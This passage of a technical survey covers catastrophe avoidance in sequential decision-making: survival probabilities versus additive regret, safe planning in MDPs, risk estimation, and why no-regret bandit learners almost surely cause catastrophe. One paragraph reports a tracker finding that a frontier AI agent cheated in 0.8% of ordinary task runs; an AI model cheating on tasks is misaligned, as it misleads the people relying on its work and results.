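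$$E\left[e^{-\lambda N}\right] = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1 - (1-e^{-\lambda})\,r_t\bigr).$$

The formula is the survival probability with each round's risk multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe is terminal. By this measure, the concentrated policy from the start (99 safe rounds and one certain catastrophe) is better than the even policy (a 2% risk in every round) as long as a catastrophe has less than about an 80% chance of being terminal. Above that, the even policy is better, even though it causes two catastrophes on average instead of one.

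It may seem natural to call the survival objective risk-averse, but in terms of the number of catastrophes it is the opposite. For small λ, *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) gives an approximation that in this notation reads

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln E\left[e^{-\lambda N}\right] \approx E[N] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(N).$$

The left side should be kept low, so variance counts in a policy's favor. A sure single catastrophe and a 5% chance of twenty have the same expected number, but the survival objective strongly favors the gamble because the gamble causes none 95% of the time. A risk-averse designer would reverse the sign in the exponent and minimize $E[e^{\lambda N}]$, which makes twenty catastrophes much more than twenty times as bad as one. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk-averse case. As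 $\lambda$ grows without bound, the risk-averse objective depends only on a policy's worst possible outcome, which is one catastrophe for the sure policy and twenty for the gamble.

If no catastrophe can follow the first, N is always 0 or 1. The expected number of catastrophes then equals the probability of one, and every positive λ, with either sign in the exponent, ranks policies the same way. Attitude to risk can therefore affect the ranking only when more than one catastrophe is possible.

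A designer may not need to know λ precisely. Marthe and colleagues prove that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a finite horizon, the best policy changes only at a finite number of breakpoints as the parameter varies. In randomly generated MDPs, the policy almost surely changes only one action at each breakpoint, in one state at one time. In a problem with many choices, the best policy therefore usually changes step by step, although the two policies in the example above differ greatly.

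### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

In a single run, the product of payoffs and its logarithm always rank two policies the same way, because the logarithm increases with the product. Their averages over runs can rank the policies differently. Baier and colleagues give an example with rewards above 1, in which an agent chooses between two options. Option b multiplies its total by 4. Option a doubles it, and after each doubling there is a 2/5 chance of another. In 60% of runs option a yields only 2, but occasionally it yields 8, 16 or more. The table gives the two averages, with logarithms to base 2.

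| Option | Expected product | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| a: keep doubling with probability 2/5 | 6 | 5/3 |
| b: multiply by 4 | 4 | 2 |

The expected product favors a, because rare long runs of doubling contribute a great deal to it. The logarithm favors b, because each doubling adds one unit to it.

There is a good argument for using the logarithm for quantities that really grow or shrink over time. Another example from Baier and colleagues is a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one, each with probability 1/2. The expected population grows by 2.5% a year, to nearly 12 times its original size after 100 years. But after 50 good and 50 bad years, the actual population would be 28% of its original size, and in the long run it almost surely dies out. The expected logarithm of the yearly growth factor is negative, which reflects what typically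 happens to the one population that exists.

When the goal is survival, the average of the products is the probability of survival. Suppose one policy has a certain payoff of 0.5. Another has a payoff of 1 in good weather, which has a probability of 80%, and 0.0001 in bad weather. The second policy gives a survival probability of 0.80002, compared with 0.5 for the first. But its expected natural logarithm is 0.2 × ln 0.0001, or −1.84, compared with −0.69 for the first, so maximizing the expected logarithm selects the policy with the lower chance of survival.

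The logarithm greatly exaggerates differences between runs that are almost certain to end in catastrophe. Raising the payoff in bad weather from 0.0001 to 0.01 would raise overall survival by only 0.002, but it would halve the weather-dependent policy's penalty under the logarithm. In this example, the logarithm ranks the two policies correctly as long as the payoff in bad weather is above 1/32.

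A bound on log regret still guarantees a minimum average survival probability for the learner. If the mentor is perfectly safe and log regret is at most ε, that minimum is $e^{-\varepsilon}$, as the previous section showed. If the mentor's survival probability is instead at least a in every run, the minimum is $a\,e^{-\varepsilon}$. With a = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the learner survives with probability at least 0.98.

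Ghosh uses a similar argument to bound the loss in the geometric mean, but there log regret only has to be small per round. Log regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds lowers the geometric mean by at most about 1%, but it guarantees survival only up to a factor of $e^{-100}$, which is worthless. Barman and colleagues object to working with logarithms because they have no lower limit and because a bound on them gives a guarantee only up to a factor. If a learner's log regret $\varepsilon$ is subconstant, that factor is $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is close to 1, so only the missing lower limit remains a serious problem.

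### Which states the benchmark faces

Whether a catastrophe becomes negligible in average additive regret also depends on where one places the benchmark. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, a learner makes one choice that determines its rewards for the rest of the run. Suppose the learner goes to Hell when the benchmark would have gone to Heaven. Both actions give the same reward in the first round, but every later round gives 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell.

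If the comparison uses the learner's own states, regret is zero, because the benchmark has to act in Hell too. If the benchmark has a separate run, it earns 1 in every round from the second on, so regret is T − 1. Plaut and colleagues use separate runs when the learner's goal is to earn reward in an MDP. Their survival objective uses the learner's states but assigns a payoff of 0 to the step into Hell. The results for a horizon of 10,000 rounds follow.

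| What the comparison uses | Benchmark's states | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | The learner's | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of survival chances | The learner's | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Sum of rewards | Its own | 9,999 | 0.9999 |
| Product of survival chances | The learner's | 1 | – |

Average regret can be low despite a catastrophe only when the sums are taken over the learner's states. With separate runs, it stays close to 1 however long the run is, so the common complaint that additive regret ignores catastrophes is too broad.

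Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, contains an early version of the problem and an argument for the lenient comparison. This comparison judges the learner on its own history, so the fatal choice counts as one wrong decision rather than the loss of T rewards. Hutter calls this "fairer" because the learner had too little information to choose correctly. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't measure how much was lost. Lack of information is also a much weaker excuse when the learner could have asked a mentor before acting.

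Under the lenient comparison, a learner can even score better by making things worse. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) considers an adversary that reacts to the learner's past actions. Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the adversary assigns the maximum loss to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps taking this action does terribly, but its regret stops growing because the benchmark would do just as badly in the same rounds.

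Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the benchmark from the start. They prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every such adversary. The proof is essentially Heaven or Hell. The adversary picks an action that the learner has some probability p of taking in the first round. If the learner takes it, every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every round has a loss of 0. Standard regret is zero, but policy regret grows in proportion to pT.

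Low policy regret becomes possible if the adversary's memory is limited, so that the learner's actions from more than m rounds ago no longer matter. In a bandit problem with k actions, Arora and colleagues get a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ by having the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds long enough for the effects of earlier actions to wear off. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) similarly assumes that opponents respond only to the learner's last m policies. Limited memory is another form of the assumption that errors are recoverable, and it rules out Hell, in which the first action matters forever.

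Even with separate runs, the sum doesn't measure survival, because a late catastrophe adds little regret. Suppose the learner can fall from Heaven into Hell at any time, and always does so with 100 rounds left out of 10,000. Its regret is 100, or $\sqrt{T}$. If it falls with $\sqrt{T}$ rounds left at every horizon $T$, its regret is sublinear even though it always ends in Hell. Low regret does limit the chance of an early catastrophe. Falling into Hell in the first half adds at least 5,000 to regret, so if expected regret against a benchmark that stays in Heaven is at most 100, the chance of falling that early is at most 2%.

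The multiplicative objective also leaves open whether to evaluate the benchmark on the agent's states or on the benchmark's own run. Suppose a self-driving car turns onto an icy road without immediate danger, but any driver on that road would then crash with probability 0.5. If the turn has a payoff of 1, the car and the benchmark both survive with probability 0.5 on the car's states, so multiplicative regret is zero. On its own run, the benchmark would have stayed on the dry road, and the regret would be 0.5. To penalize the car for the turn while still using the car's states, one has to count the turn as part of the catastrophe and give it a payoff of 0.5.

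### When adding up is better

The sum is the better objective when harms can happen repeatedly and each one matters. Suppose there are two designs for a fleet of 1,000 surgical robots. In the first, each robot independently has a 0.001 chance of killing one patient during its working life, so the expected number of deaths is 1. The second has a 0.01 chance of a shared software fault that makes every robot kill one patient, and is otherwise safe, so the expected number of deaths is 10. The chance of no deaths is 0.37 for the first design and 0.99 for the second, so the survival objective ranks the second design higher even though it kills ten times as many people on average.

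A product can also misrepresent harms that come in degrees. If a mine destroys 2 hectares of wetland a year, adding the yearly losses correctly gives 20 hectares after ten years. Treating each year's damage as a chance of losing the whole wetland would give the wrong answer. Multiplication would be right if the mine instead destroyed 2% of the remaining wetland each year, which would leave about 13% after 100 years.

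The survival objective also gives the learner no reason to avoid further catastrophes after the first. Once a robot has killed a patient, the probability of a run without deaths is zero whatever it does next. An additive objective gives the second death the same weight as the first. Exponential utility with a moderate λ gives the second less weight but doesn't ignore it, which may be sensible if one catastrophe could end everything but probably wouldn't. Choosing λ then requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is to end everything.

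## Finding the safest policy when the risks are known

An agent that wants to avoid catastrophe has to find out how risky its actions are and then choose among them. The second step, called planning, is much easier. If a designer has a complete MDP, with the probability of each next state after every action, a computer can calculate exactly which policy has the highest survival probability.

### Working backward from the last round

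Give the MDP one extra state for catastrophe, which the agent can never leave, and call all the other states safe. A safe state may still be dangerous, since the next action could cause a catastrophe. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest achievable probability of getting through rounds t to T without a catastrophe, starting from safe state s. After the last round nothing more can go wrong, so $V_{T+1}(s) = 1$. For the earlier rounds,

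$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s').$$

The sum leaves out the catastrophe state, so its probabilities add up to the action's payoff, which is the chance of surviving this round. Each step therefore multiplies that payoff by the average chance of surviving the later rounds, given that the agent survives this one.

The computer starts with round T and works back to round 1. It can do this because in an MDP the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. With 10 safe states, 2 actions and 100 rounds, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign an action to every state and round, but the recursion calculates only 2,000 averages.

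Suppose a hiker can follow a cliff path, with a 0.1 risk of a fatal fall in each round, or cross a bridge, with a 0.2 risk once and none afterwards. A hiker who stays on the path can still cross in a later round. The table shows the chance of survival for each first move, assuming the best choices after that.

| Rounds left | Path now | Bridge now | Safest first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Path |
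| 2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | Path |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.80 | Bridge |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Bridge |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Bridge |

With three rounds left, the entry for the path is 0.9 × 0.81, because a hiker who survives the first round should then stay on the path. With four or more rounds left, the entry is 0.9 × 0.80, because a hiker who survives the first round should then cross. Waiting to cross never helps, so a hiker who is going to cross should do it immediately.

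The best action therefore depends on the horizon, even on the same mountain. A hiker who doesn't know the horizon should probably cross. If the trip lasts two rounds, the probability of survival is only 0.01 lower from crossing than from staying on the path, but if it lasts ten, it is 0.45 higher.

### The same problem as a sum

One can also find the safest policy by minimizing a sum of penalties, as long as the agent is penalized for catastrophe only once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) does this with a flag that starts at 1 and changes to 0 after the first visit to an unsafe state. In each round, the penalty is the flag's value if the agent is in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The total penalty for a run is then 1 if a catastrophe ever happens and 0 if not, so the expected total is the probability of catastrophe.

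The absorbing catastrophe state has the same effect, with a cost of 1 for entering it and nothing for staying there. If $r(s,a)$ is the risk of action a in state s, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is

$$C_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s' \text{ safe}} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

Substituting $C = 1 - V$ turns this into the earlier recursion, because the risk and the probabilities of the safe next states add up to 1. The two recursions therefore always lead to the same actions.

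This sum weights each round's risk by the chance of reaching that round, so it doesn't contradict the earlier examples in which sums and products disagreed. With two rounds on the mountain, the path and the bridge both have a total risk of 0.2. But the hiker on the path faces the second 0.1 only after surviving the first, so the weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the path is slightly safer. Software for ordinary additive MDPs can solve the survival problem once the catastrophe state is added.

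For a fixed policy, the chance of reaching a forbidden state also has a formula with no recursion over time. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, multiply the expected number of visits to each non-forbidden state by the risk of going straight from there to a forbidden one, then add up the results. A hiker who never leaves the cliff path spends an average of 10 rounds there before falling, with a risk of 0.1 each round, so the total is 10 × 0.1 = 1 and a fall is eventually certain. A hiker who crosses the bridge does so once, for a total of 0.2.

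Huh and Yang also define a maximal safe set, which contains the states from which the best policy keeps the probability of catastrophe at or below a tolerance α. With α = 0.19, the hiker's starting point would belong to the set if two rounds remained but not if three did. They developed an algorithm that estimates this set without a model of the MDP, starting from a given baseline policy and gradually enlarging the region it classifies as safe. Without approximation error, every policy it tries stays within the tolerance. But the algorithm resets the environment whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state, so it is better suited to simulators than to real environments.

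### When the run has no end

Over unlimited time, an MDP with finitely many states and actions allows only two possibilities. Either some policy has a chance of reaching a region where it can stay safe forever, or every policy's survival probability goes to zero. A simple procedure finds the region:

1. Start with all the safe states.
2. Cross out every action that has any chance of causing a catastrophe or leading to a crossed-out state.
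3. Cross out every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat the last two steps until nothing changes.

In the states that remain, the agent can always choose an action that keeps it among them, so it never has to run any risk again. In the hiker's case, only the far side of the bridge remains.

No policy has any chance of surviving forever outside the region. From a state crossed out in the first pass, every action might cause a catastrophe immediately. From a state crossed out later, every action might lead to one crossed out earlier. With m safe states, any policy starting outside the region therefore has at least a fixed chance ε of catastrophe within m rounds. The chance of staying outside and surviving k stretches of m rounds is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as k grows. So the best chance of surviving forever equals the best chance of reaching the region, which is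 0.8 for the hiker.

Computing that chance takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, because adding a catastrophe state makes the problem additive. Baier and colleagues study the harder problem in which rewards multiply and can exceed 1. Their general method for MDPs needs only polynomial memory but might take exponential time. If every policy is certain to end in an absorbing state, polynomial time is enough.

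The hard part is deciding whether a product eventually goes to zero or grows without limit. This can require comparing two products of huge powers without multiplying them out, and the only polynomial-time method Baier and colleagues know of depends on one of two conjectures in number theory being true. Survival chances never exceed 1, so their product cannot grow and this difficulty disappears. If an agent returns to the same states forever, the product goes to zero unless every survival chance there is 1.

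### Comparing rates of decay

If there is no region of permanent safety, every policy has zero chance of surviving forever, but some policies last much longer than others. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, compare policies over finite horizons. One policy overtakes another if it has the higher chance of having avoided catastrophe at every horizon beyond some point.

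Two policies may take turns being ahead, in which case neither overtakes the other. For example, suppose one policy has a risk of 1/2 in every round, and another cycles through risks of 0, 7/8 and 0. In each cycle, the cycling policy is ahead after the first round, the steady policy is ahead after the second, and their survival probabilities are equal after the third.

The first result concerns MDPs in which each action leads to at most one safe state. A deterministic policy then has only one possible sequence of states for as long as it survives, so its survival probability is the product of the survival chances at each step. Taking logarithms turns the problem into an ordinary additive one, with the logarithm of each survival chance as the reward. The hiker's path has a reward of -0.105 per round, while the bridge has a reward of -0.223 once. Two rounds on the path are therefore safer than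 the bridge, but three are riskier.

With finitely many states, a fixed policy eventually repeats a loop of states, and the average logarithm around that loop determines how fast the policy's probability of safety decays. The average ignores risks taken only once, such as a 50% risk before the loop begins. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore choose a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of logarithms for every discount factor close enough to 1, which also accounts for early risks. They prove that no other deterministic policy can be at least as safe on all long horizons and safer on infinitely many.

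This argument fails when an action can lead to several safe states, because the average of the logarithms then no longer determines the survival probability. There may not be a best policy. In one example, an agent can postpone danger. Staying put carries a risk of 1/2 in each round. A detour is safe in its first round but has a risk of 3/4 in the next, and after that the risk is 1/2 again. The chance of surviving two rounds is 1/4 either way, so a detour helps only if the horizon ends halfway through it. An agent that chooses at random in each round whether to start the detour always has some chance of being halfway through when the run ends, which makes it slightly safer than any deterministic policy on every long horizon. But another agent can always do better by shifting some of the probability of starting the detour to later rounds.

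For policies that always treat the same state in the same way, there is a more general measure of decay. Suppose a delivery robot moves between clear and crowded corridors with these probabilities:

| From | To clear | To crowded | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Crowded | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The four probabilities of moving between safe states form a matrix. Multiplying a column of ones by this matrix T times gives the chance of surviving T rounds from each corridor. In the long run, each multiplication shrinks the result by the same factor, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which here is about 0.974, so the survival chances fall by about 2.6% per round. The associated eigenvector gives the ratio between them, with the chance from the crowded corridor being 84% of the chance from the clear one. After 100 rounds, the chances are about 6.4% from the crowded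 corridor and 7.6% from the clear one.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study the case where every transition is possible and the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that the fixed deterministic policy with the largest eigenvalue almost surely overtakes every other fixed deterministic policy from every starting state. They leave open whether a policy that changes over time could overtake it.

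The eigenvalue can be a poor guide over realistic horizons, though. Suppose policy A has a risk of 0.11 in every round, while policy B has a risk of 0.5 in the first round and 0.10 in each later one. (Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use these numbers for the opposite goal, reaching a state instead of avoiding it.) B's survival probability decays more slowly after the first round, but it overtakes A's only after 53 rounds, when both are about 0.2%. Almost anyone would prefer A, under which a catastrophe comes in round 9 on average, compared with round 6 under B.

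### Learning the rate of decay from data

A robot arm with cameras has too many possible states for anyone to write down the matrix. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) use recorded movements to estimate the largest eigenvalue and a matching safety score for each state and action. They train a neural network so that, on average, the score of the next state and action equals the eigenvalue times the current score. The method resembles power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and rescales the result until only the slowest-decaying part is left.

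Jang and colleagues prefer this to estimating the chance of surviving forever, which they point out is typically zero for a noisy robot in good and bad positions alike. Their theory assumes that the robot can get from any safe state to any other before a catastrophe. A one-way bridge violates this assumption. If the hiker's policy is to stay on whichever side they start on, the eigenvalues are 0.9 for the near side and 1 for the far side. The policy looks perfectly safe if judged by the larger eigenvalue, but a hiker on the near side will eventually fall.

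In the first set of experiments, agents learned four simulated tasks, such as running without dropping a ball from a plate or landing a spacecraft gently. The training method rewarded speed or progress while requiring an eigenvalue practically equal to 1. The requirement has to be this strict because episodes lasted up to 400 steps. Ignoring the effect of the starting state, an eigenvalue of 0.999 would correspond to a survival probability of only about 0.67 over 400 steps, and a 99% chance of survival would require an eigenvalue of about 0.999975.

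Jang and colleagues report that their method balanced reward and safety better than three others, one of which ignored safety. But they measured safety by the number of steps before the first failure, which hardly penalizes late failures.

The second experiment used a real UR3 robot arm, which had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. A spill outside the pan or a collision counted as a failure. The data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each step, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the safety score ranked them. Choosing the tenth-best action gave higher rates of success and safety than imitation alone, even imitation of only the successful demonstrations. Choosing the top-ranked action worked less well because the score was unreliable for actions unlike the recorded movements, and the top-ranked action was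 more likely to be one of these.

Each setting had only 20 trials, enough to show that the score helps but not that the robot is safe. Even 20 perfect trials would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. The score also depends on recorded failures, in this case 203 almond spills, and nobody could collect such a dataset for true catastrophes.

### How precisely the risks can be known

Suppose a policy has the same unknown risk r in each of n independent trials and causes no catastrophe in any of them. The probability of such a clean record is

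$$(1-r)^n \le e^{-rn},$$

which is below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 3/n. A thousand clean trials put the limit at 0.003 and a million at 0.000003.

Certifying a total risk of at most 1% over T rounds requires a limit of 0.01/T per round, which takes about 300T trials without a catastrophe. For 10,000 rounds, that is 3 million trials. Testers can instead treat each full run of T rounds as one trial, and 300 runs without a catastrophe give the same 1% limit. The amount of testing is the same, but only the runs have to be independent and equally risky, not the rounds within them. A single catastrophe during testing would raise the requirement to about 474 runs.

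This limit applies to a policy that the designer chose before testing. A planner that compares many estimated risks is likely to choose an action whose estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 actions, each with a true risk of 0.01, and testers try each one 100 times. About 37 of the actions will show no failures, by luck. A planner that treats the observed rates as the true risks will choose one of these and estimate its chance of surviving 100 rounds at 100%, when the true chance is 37%. The limit must rise from 3/n to about 7.6/n to hold for all 100 actions at once with 95% confidence.

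Small errors in the estimates can also change the plan. If the cliff path's true risk is 0.11 instead of 0.10, two rounds on it give a survival probability of 0.792, so the bridge is safer. Telling the two risks apart reliably would take several thousand trials and hundreds of deaths. Here the mistake would lower the survival probability by less than 0.01, because the options are nearly equal. Over long runs, errors that small in every round can greatly change the chance of survival.

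Published failure rates for AI agents are still far too high for a long series of runs without failure. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios covered 11 environments, and testers repeated each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). People can often detect cheating and repair the damage, so it is not itself a catastrophe. But if runs were independent and equally risky, the chance of no cheating would be $0.992^{100}$, or about 45%, over 100 runs and about 0.03% over 1,000 runs.

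Real runs may not be equally risky. An average of 0.8% could also mean that the agent cheats 20% of the time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others. A user whose tasks all resembled that one scenario would have almost no chance of 100 clean runs, while someone whose tasks were all like the other 24 would see no cheating.

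## Why standard no-regret algorithms almost surely cause a catastrophe

Suppose a learner can choose between two actions for 1,000,000 rounds. One is safe and the other has a 0.01 risk of catastrophe per use, but the learner doesn't know which is which. An exploring learner uses the risky action 1,000 times before it settles on the safe one. Its per-round risks add up to 10, an average of only 0.00001 per round, yet it avoids catastrophe with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A committing learner picks an action by coin toss and uses it in every round. Its risks add up to 5,000 in expectation, but it avoids catastrophe with probability 0.5. Minimizing the sum of the risks therefore leads to exploring, even though committing gives a much higher chance of avoiding catastrophe, which depends on the product of the per-round survival probabilities.

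More generally, if the risky action has a risk of r and the explorer uses it n times, its additive regret is rn and its survival probability is $(1-r)^n$. If n grows without limit but more slowly than T, the explorer is a no-regret learner whose survival probability goes to zero. The committer's expected regret is rT/2, so it fails the no-regret standard, but its survival probability never falls below one half.

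If the only sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, no learner can do better than the coin toss. Until the first catastrophe both actions look the same, so the learner's choices can't depend on which one is risky. Suppose that in a run without a catastrophe it would use one action n times and the other T − n times. If each action is equally likely to be the risky one, the learner survives with probability

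$$\tfrac12(1-r)^{n} + \tfrac12(1-r)^{T-n}.$$

Because $(1-r)^n$ is convex in n, the survival probability is highest when n is 0 or T, which means committing to one action, and lowest when the learner uses both actions equally often. Over a million rounds with r = 0.01, an even split gives a survival probability of about $10^{-2182}$.

### Optimism and the logarithm of the horizon

Many bandit algorithms explore by being optimistic. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm calculates how good each action could plausibly be, given the rewards so far, and uses the one with the highest value. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analyzed a simple version. In round t, action i has the index

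$$\text{average reward of } i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has used it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the learner uses the action and slowly grows while the learner neglects it, so even an action with a poor record eventually gets another try. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives the resulting bound on regret, which is at most $(8k/\Delta)\ln T + 5k$ for k actions, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best average rewards. This is far below the √T of the general guarantees.

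If the reward is 1 for surviving a round and 0 for a catastrophe, UCB does as badly as possible in the two-action example. Until a catastrophe occurs, both actions have an average reward of 1, so only their exploration bonuses differ and the algorithm alternates between them. This even split has a survival probability of $10^{-2182}$. A larger penalty for catastrophe wouldn't help, because the algorithm reacts only to penalties it has already received.

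A learner may also get a reward unrelated to catastrophe. Suppose a surgical robot earns a score for how quickly each patient recovers, and one of its techniques has both a lower average score and a 1% risk of killing the patient. The robot can then learn from the scores alone that the technique is inferior. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) proves a lower bound on the number of patients this takes for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the true averages are.

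Their limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler number I, which measures how much evidence one use of an inferior action gives, on average, that its rewards don't come from the best action's distribution. Let N be the number of times the learner uses the inferior action in T rounds. For every ε > 0,

$$\Pr\!\left(N \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\ln T}{I}\right) \to 1 \quad\text{as } T\to\infty.$$

The more familiar form of the theorem is about the average of N, and hence expected regret. As with total risk, a large average alone wouldn't show that a catastrophe is likely. The version in probability is stronger because it means the learner tries the inferior action about ln T times in nearly every run.

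The proof compares the true world with an imagined one in which the inferior action is slightly better than all the others. In the imagined world, a consistently good learner must use that action in almost every round, so the probability that it does so only about ln T times is not much more than 1/T. After m uses, the likelihood ratio of the observed rewards between the two worlds is about $e^{Im}$. If m is less than $(1-\varepsilon)\ln T/I$, this ratio is below roughly $T^{1-\varepsilon}$. That is too small to offset a probability near 1/T, so the learner is also unlikely to use the action so few times in the true world.

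Now suppose each use of the inferior action carries a fixed risk r, independent of the rewards. The survival probability is at most the chance that N falls short of Lai and Robbins's limit, plus

$$(1-r)^{(1-\varepsilon)\ln T/I} = T^{(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-r)/I}.$$

Both terms go to zero, so a consistently good learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe if T is large enough. How large T must be depends on I. For normally distributed rewards, I is half the square of the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The table gives the number of tries at the limit, $\ln T/I$, for a million rounds. The theorem holds only as T grows, so the figures are a rough guide.

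| Gap in average reward | Tries of the inferior action | Survival probability if each try has a risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 442 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2,763 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The number of tries depends only on the rewards, so the learner tries an inferior action more often the closer its reward is to the best, however deadly the action is. Lai and Robbins suggest clinical trials as an application. There, their theorem means that the number of patients who receive each inferior treatment must grow like ln T. That is reasonable if the treatment is slightly less effective, but not if it is sometimes fatal.

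Lai and Robbins assume that there could always be an action slightly better than the current best. This assumption excludes problems in which the best action always gets the highest possible reward. In those problems, a single failure shows that an action is inferior.

### When a catastrophe is certain

A learner can get good average reward with very little exploration. Lai and Robbins describe an earlier scheme by Robbins for two actions, in which each action has its own list of increasingly sparse rounds when the learner must use it. In all other rounds, the learner uses the action with the higher average reward so far. If the list for a risky action is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the learner is forced to try it only 20 times in a million rounds. If each try has a 0.01 chance of catastrophe, the learner survives all 20 with probability 0.82. But the list never ends, so the probability of surviving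 forever is zero.

The Borel–Cantelli lemma generalizes this. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them happen. If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many happen. A learner's risks are not independent, because its choices depend on earlier rewards. Paul Lévy's extension of the lemma covers this case by using the probability of each event given everything that happened before it. With probability 1, a run contains infinitely many of the events if and only if its conditional probabilities sum to infinity.

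For a catastrophe that ends the run, one can get an exact condition by simulating the learner with catastrophes switched off, so that each round continues as if the learner had survived. The true survival probability is then the average, over simulated runs, of the product of the payoffs. Since the products are never negative, their average is zero only if almost every product is zero. **A catastrophe is therefore almost sure, meaning that it has probability 1, exactly when in almost every simulated run the risks add up to infinity or some round has a risk of 1.**

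A catastrophe that happens almost surely may still take a very long time to happen. Suppose a learner has one safe action and one that causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01 per use. In round $t$ it explores with probability $1/t$, choosing either action with equal probability, and otherwise uses the safe action. The risk in round $t$ is then $0.005/t$. These risks have an infinite sum, so a catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1. But the learner survives a million rounds with probability 0.93, and its chance of survival doesn't fall to one half until about $10^{60}$ rounds. If the risky action instead causes a catastrophe with probability 0.5 per use, the learner survives a million rounds with probability of only about 0.03.

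A learner that explores even less, with probability $1/t^2$ in round $t$, has some chance of surviving forever because it explores only about 1.6 times on average in an endless run. But that is too few times to reliably find out which action is better.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that any method of exploration, however sophisticated, faces this problem if it is good enough to succeed in every environment. The agent acts without resets and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision, including one that changes over time or depends on the agent's entire history.

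An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position with probability 1. More distant rewards count less. This is again the lenient comparison, which an agent stuck in a trap can pass.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's expected future reward never comes arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, Cohen and his coauthors prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognizable situation in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some probability ε > 0. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is either destroyed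 or eventually stops getting such opportunities, which they describe as incapacitation.

The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent follows some computable policy only n times from a situation that keeps recurring. Imagine another environment, identical to the true one except that following the policy once more would bring maximal reward forever. The agent never does so, and therefore behaves the same in both environments. In the imagined one, it keeps passing up an expected reward of 1 for something worse, so it is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the policy infinitely often.
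2. One of the policies it tries causes its destruction with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero.

The paper also proves a version for agents whose shortfall in expected reward vanishes only on average over time. This version requires the opportunity for destruction to recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

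The word "incapacitated" makes the second outcome sound worse than it has to be. A hiker who has crossed a bridge to permanently safe ground can no longer suffer a fatal fall, and so satisfies the theorem without losing anything. Cohen and colleagues grant that the word wouldn't fit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of ability to be unable to reach destruction, since a person can self-harm even with a pen.

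A more basic objection is that the theorem requires success in *every* computable environment, including absurd ones in which one more jump off a cliff leads to paradise. Cohen and colleagues think designers should reject that requirement. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and realized that he could never safely rule it out.

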